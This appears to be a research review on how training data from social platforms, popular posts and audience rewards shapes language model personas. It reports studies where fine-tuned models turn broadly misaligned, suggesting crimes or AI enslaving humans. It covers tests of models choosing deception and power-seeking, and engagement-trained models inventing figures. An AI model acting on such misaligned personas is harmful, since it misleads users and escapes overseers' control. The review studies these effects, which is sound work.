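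The example predicts that changing the weight has its greatest proportional effect when the prompt gives little sign of its source. It also shows that testing only on forum threads can mislead, because a thread-like prompt at 5% weight produces about as much hostility as the average prompt at 50%. The small Reddit-trained model in Facebook's BlenderBot research fits the formula, since its replies were unsafe less often in small talk than in Reddit threads.

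Post-training fits into the same scheme. Marks and colleagues describe a strict version of their view in which every training example is evidence about the speaker. Types of speaker that would probably have given the answer in the example gain weight, and the others lose it. In the invented case, other writers would answer courteously 99% of the time and platform users 90% of the time, so each courteous training example divides the odds of the platform type by 1.1. Raising the platform weight from 5% to 50% multiplied those odds by 19, so only 31 courteous examples would cancel the whole increase.

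Developers use far more than 31 examples, so on this reasoning the platform weight should hardly affect an assistant's courtesy. The weight could still affect traits that the examples don't test. If platform users and other writers would have answered the training questions identically, post-training doesn't favor either type, and their proportions from pretraining stay the same. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version "somewhat too strong" for the evidence, so the number 31 only illustrates the direction of the effect.

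The formula simplifies by treating a platform as one type of speaker, although r/AskHistorians and 4chan have little in common. It also assumes that the model can distinguish the types and keeps their habits separate, so in the example, other writers remain hostile 1% of the time however much platform text the developer adds. If training on threads also made the model ruder when it imitated an encyclopedia or an assistant, the formula would not account for the change. This kind of spillover is a large part of what people worry about, and only experiments can show whether it happens.

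### When narrow training changes general behaviour

Several lines of research show that training text can change a model's general traits, although none isolates the effect of platform conversation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and argued that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces harmful behaviour in general.

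In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). This suggests that the code itself did not cause the misalignment. The persona account explains the difference well, because someone who hides flaws in code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, whereas someone who writes flawed code for a class is doing as asked.

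At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used GPT-4o to write wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and found that training on any of these sets made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. In a mixture of good and bad health advice, 25% bad advice was enough to cause misalignment.

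Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the models. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", was activated by quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Several others were activated by sarcasm, and one by scathing reviews. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

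Sarcasm and scathing reviews are common on social platforms, but the evidence does not show that these features came from platform text. Wang and colleagues interpreted the features with examples from WebText, which contains no Reddit comments, and did not test which text had created them.

Other experiments support the idea that the harmful persona exists before the narrow training begins. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that fine-tuning an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on harmful data from four unrelated fields relied on the same small set of internal directions. Removing those directions from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff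 and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

However, harmful training does more than select one ready-made villainous persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned separately on six harmful datasets developed distinct personas depending on the dataset. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play a range of distinct characters. If so, a change in questionnaire scores after such training could reflect general damage as well as a shift towards a worse persona.

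Language models wrote most of the harmful datasets in these experiments, which matters when applying the results to what people write on social platforms. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's own mistakes, such as wrong solutions to maths problems and vulnerable code from public projects. Misaligned answers appeared mainly when the model had become incoherent. Among coherent models, the rate of misaligned answers was below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Training on harmless human-written data had much the same effect, so the training probably caused misaligned answers by disrupting the model's usual way of writing, not through the mistakes in the data.

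Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested human writing more directly. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 features linked to misalignment in four open models. Most of the top documents were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, or fan pages about fictional characters. They then turned some of these documents into training examples by adding suitable questions and tidying the text without changing its tone or meaning. Models fine-tuned on these examples gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time, and the higher rates within that range came with a lot of incoherence.

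When a language model instead used each document as the starting point for a new question and answer, the rate reached about 10% while the answers stayed mostly coherent. Content mattered, since examples based on random documents produced a rate of only 4% in one of the models, Gemma 3. But the right content was not enough. It also had to be written as an assistant's answer, or perhaps in a language model's phrasing, and Vetter and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

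These results suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant instead of teaching a new one. If so, platform text could supply a model with hostile personas without making its assistant hostile. But the results are only weak evidence that platform text is harmless, because the experiments trained finished assistants on about a thousand documents at a time. A developer may put billions of tokens of conversation into pretraining, before the model has an assistant persona.

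Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse, at least in this form. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%.

### Tracing a trait back through pretraining

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure traits inside a model. They prompted a model to show a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, then prompted it to show the opposite, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers that it computes as it processes text. The difference between the two averages is a persona vector:

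v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

A researcher can steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it generates text. If the output then shows more of the trait, the vector has some causal influence on that trait. Marks and colleagues report that the vector for "evil" breaks down into finer features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, all of which activate on examples in pretraining text.

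Persona vectors can also help assess training data. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that a model tended to express a trait more strongly the farther fine-tuning had moved it along that trait's vector. They proposed using the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training. The same check could, in principle, show whether a collection of Reddit threads would push a model towards rudeness, but it would still have to distinguish text that contains rudeness from text that makes an assistant rude.

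In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these vectors in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. A base model does not reliably follow instructions to adopt a persona, so they described a character called Alex who had one of the traits and asked the model what Alex would do, for example after finding a neighbour's wallet. Another language model scored the answers.

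Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining. They could have formed earlier, because the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the effect of the "humorous" vector had barely emerged by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because malice is simple and found everywhere online, whereas humour requires abilities the base model was still developing.

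Vectors from early in pretraining could also steer the finished assistant, so post-training had not erased those directions. It did change how strongly the assistant responded to them. Training the assistant to imitate example answers weakened the impolite trait, probably because the examples were polite, but malice and sycophancy weakened only with preference tuning. The vectors kept changing throughout pretraining, and the earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions, where 1 means the same direction. Results were broadly similar in Apertus, although most of its earlier "evil" vectors had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

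This is good evidence that a model can represent general traits long before anyone trains it to be an assistant. It is much weaker evidence of where the traits come from, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not vary the training data. A direction that forms so early probably doesn't depend on one rare source. Insults and manipulation also occur in novels, news reports and film scripts, so the same directions might form even if a developer removed every forum from the data.

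### The alignment pretraining experiment

Changing the pretraining text and comparing the resulting models is a much stronger test. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* to find out whether writing about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it takes the role of an AI. If most of the text about AI in a model's training data describes machines that deceive people or resist shutdown, the model might learn to predict such behaviour from an AI assistant, and so produce it.

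The researchers compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion more in mid-training. The first model received ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings, which affected 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The other two received the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

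The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one that would serve an AI's own interests. One question asked whether an AI designing its successor would make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues averaged the results over eight versions of each prompt, including both answer orders. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents and tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

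| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, base model | Base model, questions without matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column covers the questions with matching documents, after the researchers told each model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. All four models went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference tuning on about 270,000 pairs of answers.

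Adding good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations and lasted through post-training. By the strict calculation above, millions of post-training examples should have erased any difference in what the models had learned earlier. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while their own questions concerned deception and power-seeking. This fits the idea that pretraining has the most lasting influence on traits that post-training doesn't address.

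Bad examples had a weaker and stranger effect. They raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points but had no effect on questions without matching documents. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to target in post-training. Timing also mattered. When they added the bad examples only in a final round of continual pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, the base model chose the misaligned action 73% of the time. After post-training, the figure was still 43%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

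The experiment had only one training run for each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Each question offered two ready-made answers, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would act in a long conversation. The most effective documents also closely resembled the test. When Tice and colleagues instead used fiction about kind and reliable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, the benefit was much smaller. The general tone of conversations between people may influence an AI's choices even less than these stories did, but the experiment did not vary that tone. All four models started from DCLM, the web corpus whose quality filter favours pages that resemble popular Reddit explanations, so comparing them cannot show the effect of that preference.

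Tice and colleagues also gave the models a general personality test, which is more relevant to the concerns about social platforms. Its 8,000 multiple-choice questions cover five broad traits, including agreeableness, and the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The base model whose training included text about well-behaved AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the one trained on ordinary text, but the models differed little on the five broad traits. The model trained on text that contained almost nothing about AI scored higher on the dark traits, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and answered closer to random.

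Post-training removed most of the effect on the dark-triad scores. Some models still scored higher on psychopathy, but the researchers considered those results inconclusive. But the same post-training left a 25-point gap between the ordinary model and the best one on the questions about AI conduct. Hostility and vanity are more like the traits in the personality test than like AI conduct, and developers have many ordinary conversations they can use to train them away. A personality change found after training a model on popular posts could therefore shrink considerably once the model has had full post-training.

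## Training on posts chosen or rewarded for engagement

A developer can train a model on popular posts, so that it learns to predict that kind of writing, or reward the model for writing posts that an audience prefers. Researchers have reported worse behaviour from both methods, although the size of the effect depends heavily on what they compared the trained model with.

The best-known experiment with popular posts is by Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. "Brain rot" is slang for the mental decline that people blame on trivial online content, and the researchers tested whether such content harms language models in a similar way. A revision in October 2026 added several comparisons and redefined one control group, so some figures differ from those that circulated in 2025.

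### The brain rot experiment

Xing and colleagues started with a million public tweets and defined junk in two ways. The first was based on engagement. They measured a tweet's popularity by adding up its likes, retweets, replies and quotes, and counted tweets of fewer than 30 tokens with a popularity above 500 as junk. Tweets of more than 100 tokens with a popularity of zero served as the control.

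The second definition was based on content. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled tweets as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait or boasts about a perfect lifestyle. It labelled accurate, thoughtful or educational tweets as high quality. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, an earlier version of the paper, people who checked a sample agreed with 76% of the model's labels but disagreed with about three in ten of the junk labels.

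Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers continued pretraining four finished assistants on these sets. The assistants were Meta's Llama 3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on its tweets three times. Some models received only junk or only control tweets, and others received a mixture.

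Training on raw tweets damages a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers repeated instruction tuning afterward with 5,000 examples. This raised the score of the Llama model trained on popular tweets from 30 to 72 on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts. For comparison, they gave the original Llama model the same instruction tuning but no tweets.

The reasoning test, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions, and the researchers told the models to think step by step. For safety, they used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated how dangerous each reply was, and higher scores mean greater risk. The personality test, TRAIT, covers the same eight traits as the one in the alignment pretraining experiment. Each question describes a situation and offers several responses. The score for a trait is the percentage of valid answers that choose a response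 typical of that trait, as *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) explains. These are the main results for Llama 3 8B under the engagement definition:

| Tweets used in training | Reasoning | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and popular | 57.2 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 47.0 | 64.3 |
| Long, with no engagement | 72.1 | 68.0 | 39.7 | 21.9 | 75.3 |
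| None | 77.2 | 61.4 | 2.2 | 33.5 | 75.6 |

The model trained on short, popular tweets did worst on every measure. Its psychopathy score, which attracted the most attention, rose from 2.2 to 75.7. The score also rose about half as much in the model trained on long tweets that nobody had liked or shared, so about half of the increase occurred without any selection for engagement.

### Skipped reasoning and incomplete repair

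The clearest change in behaviour was that the model often answered without reasoning first. Training on popular tweets lowered Llama's score on the science questions by 6 points, from 47.5% to 41.6%, when it had to answer directly. When it could write out its reasoning first, the score fell by 20 points, so it had lost much of the benefit of thinking step by step.

GPT-4o-mini classified the wrong answers by type of error. The model trained on popular tweets got 501 questions wrong, and 75% of those answers contained no reasoning. In other cases the model reasoned without a plan, or listed several steps and completed only some of them. Xing and colleagues call all these failures thought-skipping.

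One explanation is that short tweets teach a model to write short answers. To test this, the researchers trained another model on short tweets regardless of popularity. It got 402 questions wrong, and about 120 of those answers (30%) contained no reasoning, compared with about 375 from the model trained on tweets that were both short and popular. The tweets' brevity was part of the problem, but their popularity evidently made it worse.

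*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* reports a correlation of just 0.08 between popularity and length in its collection of tweets, so the researchers could study the two separately. Training on popular tweets lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points relative to unpopular ones, and training on short tweets lowered it by 10.0 points relative to long ones. Length had a slightly larger effect than popularity on RULER and a much larger one on AdvBench, where short tweets raised the risk score by 28.6 points and popular tweets raised it by 6.4.

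Popularity is a better indicator of brain rot than length only for reasoning, although the paper's summary states this without the limit. A developer worried about harmful requests has more reason to avoid short tweets than popular ones. The comparison did not cover personality, so either popularity or length could be responsible for the rise in psychopathy.

It is unclear why popularity should affect reasoning. The popular tweets were no more repetitive than the control tweets, and their vocabulary was about as varied. They were angrier, which fits what Milli and colleagues found about Twitter's ranking system. They were also more negative and used "I" and "me" more often. None of these differences explains why a model would leave out steps in a science problem.

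Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. They increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and the larger set contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the comparison model on reasoning, 9 points below it on RULER and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench. Further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of cleaned web text helped less than instruction tuning.

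Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answers reduced thought-skipping but produced more errors overall. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked better, bringing the rate of thought-skipping close to normal after six rounds. Some of that improvement probably came from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge, since its comments pointed out factual and logical mistakes.

The researchers conclude that the damage is "deeply internalized". A more cautious conclusion is that this particular repair was too weak. The instruction examples came from Alpaca, a 2023 collection of mostly brief answers to everyday requests, so the dataset offers little practice in long reasoning or in refusing dangerous requests. Tice and colleagues removed most of the dark-triad differences with post-training that used more than 40 times as many example conversations. No published study has yet applied post-training on that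 scale to a model trained on popular tweets.

### How much of the change came from engagement

The control tweets were unusual, so comparing them with popular tweets may not isolate the effect of engagement. They were chosen from tweets of more than 100 tokens, which made up 1.3% of the collection. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* dates the collection to 2010, when Twitter limited posts to 140 characters, or about 35 tokens of ordinary English. Even the later limit of 280 characters allows only about 70. Tweets of more than 100 tokens therefore probably consisted largely of links, hashtags and user names, and some may be more recent than the stated date. Among the controls, 14% were exact duplicates, compared with 5% of the popular tweets, which suggests a fair amount of automated posting.

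The choice of control tweets also affects the estimated harm from popular tweets. The earlier version of the paper allowed control tweets with a popularity of up to 500, and the model trained on them scored 74.9 on reasoning. With a limit of zero, the control model scored 72.1, so the estimated harm fell from 17.7 points to 14.9 even though the popular tweets were the same.

The revision includes two more natural comparisons, in which Xing and colleagues trained Llama on a random sample of tweets and, separately, on the same number of tokens from C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Llama scored 66.8 on the reasoning test after training on the random tweets and 66.6 after the web pages, so ordinary tweets did no more damage on this test than ordinary web pages. Short, popular tweets lowered the score by about 9 points more, which is good evidence that something about them is especially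 harmful to reasoning.

The AdvBench results give less support to the engagement explanation. The risk score was 61.4 without further pretraining, 75.2 after web pages, 83.1 after random tweets and 88.8 after short, popular ones. Web pages alone produced about half of the total increase. Replacing them with random tweets added about 8 points, and choosing short, popular tweets added about 6 more. Qi and others had already found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The revision doesn't give personality scores for random tweets or web pages, so the same calculation can't be done for psychopathy.

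If popular tweets caused these changes, a larger share of them should generally have a larger effect. The reasoning score followed this pattern closely, falling from 72.1 to 71.2, 69.3, 64.1 and 57.2 as the junk share rose from 0% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. The psychopathy score did not follow it, dropping from 39.7 at 0% to 29.4 at 50% and then jumping to 74.1 at 80%. The narcissism score exceeded the comparison model's only when all the tweets were junk.

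The results were even less regular under the content definition. The reasoning score stayed at about 77 until the training set was entirely junk, when it fell to 67.7. The psychopathy score was 25.8 with only high-quality tweets, 9.3 with 80% junk and 46.1 with 100% junk. Such large swings suggest that something other than the amount of junk affects the psychopathy score. The paper reports a single score for each mixture, and repeated training runs would help show how much of the variation is due to chance.

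The content results also suggest that toxicity in the tweets isn't enough to make an assistant disagreeable. If it were, both kinds of junk should have done so, because a classifier rated them almost equally toxic. But the Llama model trained on content junk was more agreeable than its control (82.0 against 70.6) and slightly less narcissistic, though it was also more psychopathic.

The effect on personality also varied greatly from model to model:

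| Model | Psychopathy: popular tweets / control / no tweets | Reasoning: popular tweets / control / no tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.7 / 39.7 / 2.2 | 57.2 / 72.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 83.5 / 88.0 / 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.2 / 4.4 / 9.5 | 31.4 / 38.1 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.1 / 0.8 / 21.5 | 86.4 / 90.3 / 89.9 |

All four models reasoned worse after training on popular tweets than on control tweets. Agreeableness also fell in all four, though by less than 3 points in the Qwen models. The finding that popular tweets make models psychopathic depends mostly on Llama, the only model whose psychopathy score rose sharply. Qwen2.5 7B stayed near zero, Qwen2.5 0.5B ended less than 3 points above its score without any tweets, and Qwen3 4B scored far lower after either kind of tweet than it had without any.

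Questionnaire scores need careful interpretation. Xing and colleagues argue that TRAIT is better than a self-description because its questions present concrete situations, but it is still a multiple-choice test, and choosing a callous answer from a list is different from treating a user callously. Harmless text can also change the scores. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) reports personality shifts after continual pretraining on subjects such as mathematics, and attributes one model's high agreeableness partly to mathematicians' use of "we".

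The scores can also depend on the prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes a model that had learned an invented word during training that included unsafe material. The model scored low on all three dark traits until the researchers put the word in its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and then all three scores rose almost to the maximum. A score under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of character. Long conversations on ordinary subjects would better test whether Llama had become unpleasant.

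All of these models were already assistants before they were trained on the experiment's tweets. The doses are shares of a small, late update, so a 20% dose of popular tweets is not equivalent to pretraining on a corpus that is one-fifth Twitter. In the alignment pretraining experiment, bad examples also did the most harm to the base model when they came last, so popular tweets scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining could have a much weaker effect. The effect could also be different, because the model would train on the tweets before it had an assistant persona to disturb.

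The results also depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes a model's parameters. At one tenth of the original rate, the gap on RULER between the models trained on popular and control tweets shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. At ten times the original rate, even the model trained on control tweets scored only 40.3, less than half its score at the original rate.

Larger models may also be affected. After the researchers trained Llama 3 70B on short, popular tweets, its score on the science questions fell from 57.8% to 52.7% when it answered without written reasoning, a loss similar to that of the 8-billion-parameter version. But the researchers ran no control for the larger model, so training on any text might have caused some of the loss.

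The experiment is most relevant to a developer who wants to update a finished assistant with recent posts. It gives such a developer good reason to check whether the model still reasons before answering. It is much weaker evidence about whether the posts in a large pretraining corpus make a model vain or cruel.

### Rewarding a model for winning an audience

Popularity is a noisy measure of how a post is written. Xing and colleagues point out that a poor post can do well because an influential account published it. A model trained on popular posts also learns only from what people chose to write. If a developer instead makes a model compete for an audience, the audience can directly compare two posts about the same event, so its choice depends much more on the wording. The training can then reinforce any winning tactics, including ones that are rare in human writing.

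Preference tuning on forum votes falls between these cases. The model learns which of two comments an audience preferred, but people wrote both, so it is not learning from the success of its own attempts.

El and Zou (2025) tested direct competition in *Moloch's Bargain*, a title that refers to succeeding in a competition by giving up good behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates for Congress, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to remain faithful to the source. For social media, the goal was to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

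For each source text, a model wrote two messages, with its reasoning before each one. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people commenting on the messages and choosing one. It worked from short biographies, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up British actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. Training reduced the quantity

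L(θ) = − Σ log p(winning message | source text; θ), summed over the source texts.

This is the same kind of objective as in pretraining, but the model itself wrote the text and an audience selected it. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict all twenty people's comments, so that it could learn why a message had won or lost.

The gains in popularity were modest. After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the original model 57.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. Llama's did so 52.4% of the time. In the election task, the win rates were 53.0% for Qwen and 54.9% for Llama. In sales, Llama's was 55.9%, but Qwen barely improved, at 50.5%.

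GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of bad behaviour. The table shows how often it found each one before and after training with text feedback:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
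| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most of the rates rose, but from low starting points. The study's most quoted result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 29%, even though its posts had become more popular. In sales, Llama's 14% increase in misrepresentation was about three more pitches in 1,024.

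The paper's summary also combines results from different models and methods. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that these came from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all describe the same model.

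In this study, "disinformation" means only numbers or quantitative claims that GPT-4o judged to be absent from the source text. In one example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. This is an inaccuracy, and the instructions had forbidden it. But the check would miss a false claim without numbers, and it would flag a true number that the model remembered from elsewhere. People reviewed only 20 examples of each behaviour to check GPT-4o's judgements.

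El and Zou repeated the study with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again became more popular. Populist language and misrepresentation increased again, by averages of 19% and 18%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. On social media, disinformation rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three cases.

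The second set of results also shows roughly how noisy the measurements are. The original Qwen model had not yet learned from either audience, so its rate of social media disinformation should have been about the same both times, but it was 1.7% in one set and 2.7% in the other. Several of the increases attributed to training are no larger than that difference. Qwen's rise with text feedback is more convincing, because the rate reached 4.8% with both audiences.

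In a test with 49 pairs of sales pitches, human participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its success rate with the simulated customers. The test measured only the appeal of sales pitches, so it doesn't show that people would reward invented casualty figures. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge.

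The study therefore suggests that rewarding a model for pleasing an audience can, but does not always, make it less faithful to its sources, even when it is instructed to be accurate. In later research on persuasion, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning that rewards only persuasion can produce misaligned behaviour without any instruction to misbehave, and that suitable safeguards can reduce it.

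Some companies already restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the tasks of selling products and winning likes.

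## Hostility and agreement with hostile comments

The engagement experiments measured personality mostly with multiple-choice questions. Other researchers have looked for hostility in what models write, so they have had to define it. A model can be hostile directly, by insulting, threatening or demeaning someone. It can also be hostile by agreeing with an insult, even if its reply would be harmless out of context. In one Reddit thread from 2019, for example, a user described Alabama as "a garbage state", and a language model that researchers were testing replied, "No surprises there."

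A model trained on many insults may be good at recognising them, and a forum could use it as a moderator. A high score for detecting hate speech therefore doesn't show that a model is hateful. A low rate of insults in a model's own replies also doesn't show that it will object to insults from other people.

### How classifiers score toxicity

Researchers score toxicity with classifiers that depend on human judgement. They pay people to label a sample of comments as toxic or not, and the classifiers learn to predict those labels.

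People often disagree about whether a comment is offensive and whether a reply agrees with an earlier comment. In *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021), five crowdworkers labeled each of 2,000 Reddit threads. Pairs of workers agreed 83% of the time on whether a comment was offensive, but they would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.42 on offensiveness and only 0.22 on whether a reply agreed with an earlier comment. The researchers counted a comment as offensive if at least two of the five workers said it was. Pooling the labels helped, and on 40 threads the combined labels closely matched those of one careful annotator.

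The best classifier in the study had an F1 score of 0.71 for offensive language. It scored lower on replies written by language models, with 0.67 for GPT-3 and 0.49 for DialoGPT, a smaller chatbot model. That is a serious weakness in a tool for measuring how offensive models are. Agreement was even harder to detect, with an F1 score of 0.35. People often agree or disagree indirectly, such as by answering a claim with a sarcastic "Oh really?"

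Classifiers can flag friendly swearing and miss a politely worded insult. They can also be unfair to particular groups of writers. Sap and others reported in 2019 that hate speech classifiers were more likely to wrongly flag tweets in African American English.

False alarms matter most when hostility is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of a model's replies are toxic, the classifier flags about 2.9% of all replies, and more than two thirds of those are harmless. If the developer then cuts the share of toxic replies tenfold, the flagged share falls only to 2.1%. People would miss most of this improvement unless they checked the flagged replies. The problem is particularly relevant to current assistants, which seldom insult anyone unless asked.

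### How people and models answer offensive comments

Baheti and colleagues studied how people respond to offensive comments on Reddit and whether language models respond the same way. They collected threads written between May and October 2019, half from Reddit as a whole and half from ten subreddits with a lot of offensive content. Within each half, they picked 500 threads at random and another 500 because a classifier rated the last comment as offensive. The study's absolute rates therefore don't describe ordinary Reddit threads, but comparisons within it are still informative.

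Two models then added a reply to every thread. One was DialoGPT, which Microsoft had trained on 147 million Reddit threads after removing those that contained offensive phrases. The researchers told the other, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, that it was continuing a conversation on Reddit. The crowdworkers labelled the models' replies as well as the people's.

People agreed with offensive comments in 42% of their replies and with inoffensive ones in 13%. This sample was unusual, but the researchers found a similar gap when they ran their classifiers on 5 million threads, where people were again about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments. The gap was smaller for the models, both of which were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

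Most of the models' offensive replies were directly offensive. GPT-3 wrote 389 offensive replies to the 2,000 threads (19%) and DialoGPT wrote 179 (9%), both lower rates than people's. Reddit users insulted both individuals and groups, such as feminists or religious people, while the models more often insulted individuals and women.

Microsoft's filter kept most profanity out of DialoGPT's replies, but some were still offensive in ordinary words. The researchers checked each offensive reply against a list of 378 offensive words, phrases and patterns. They found profanity in 66% of the offensive replies by Reddit users, 40% of GPT-3's and 3% of DialoGPT's. For DialoGPT, that was 6 replies out of 179, so a filter based on this list would have missed the other 173.

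These results are only weak evidence that Reddit comments made the models hostile. GPT-3 was more offensive than DialoGPT, even though OpenAI had trained it mainly on web pages and books and DialoGPT's conversational training came entirely from Reddit. GPT-3 also had no comparable filter, and its replies were much longer, which left more room for offensive content. Every prompt was a Reddit thread, so the results may not apply to ordinary requests.

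### Who replies to an offensive comment

Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it. As a hypothetical example of how this could produce the pattern, suppose 100 people read an offensive comment and 20 of them agree with it. If 30% of those who agree reply, and 10% of the others do, the comment gets 6 agreeing replies and 8 others. About 43% of the replies agree with the comment, compared with 20% of the readers.

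Now suppose that 20 out of 100 readers also agree with an inoffensive comment. Most of them vote for it instead of replying, so only 6% of them reply. As before, 10% of the others reply. About 13% of the replies then agree. These numbers come close to both measured rates, even though the same share of readers agrees with each comment.

A model trained on these threads would learn only from the replies, because people who read a comment and move on leave no text. It could predict the replies accurately and still give a misleading picture of how people react to insults.

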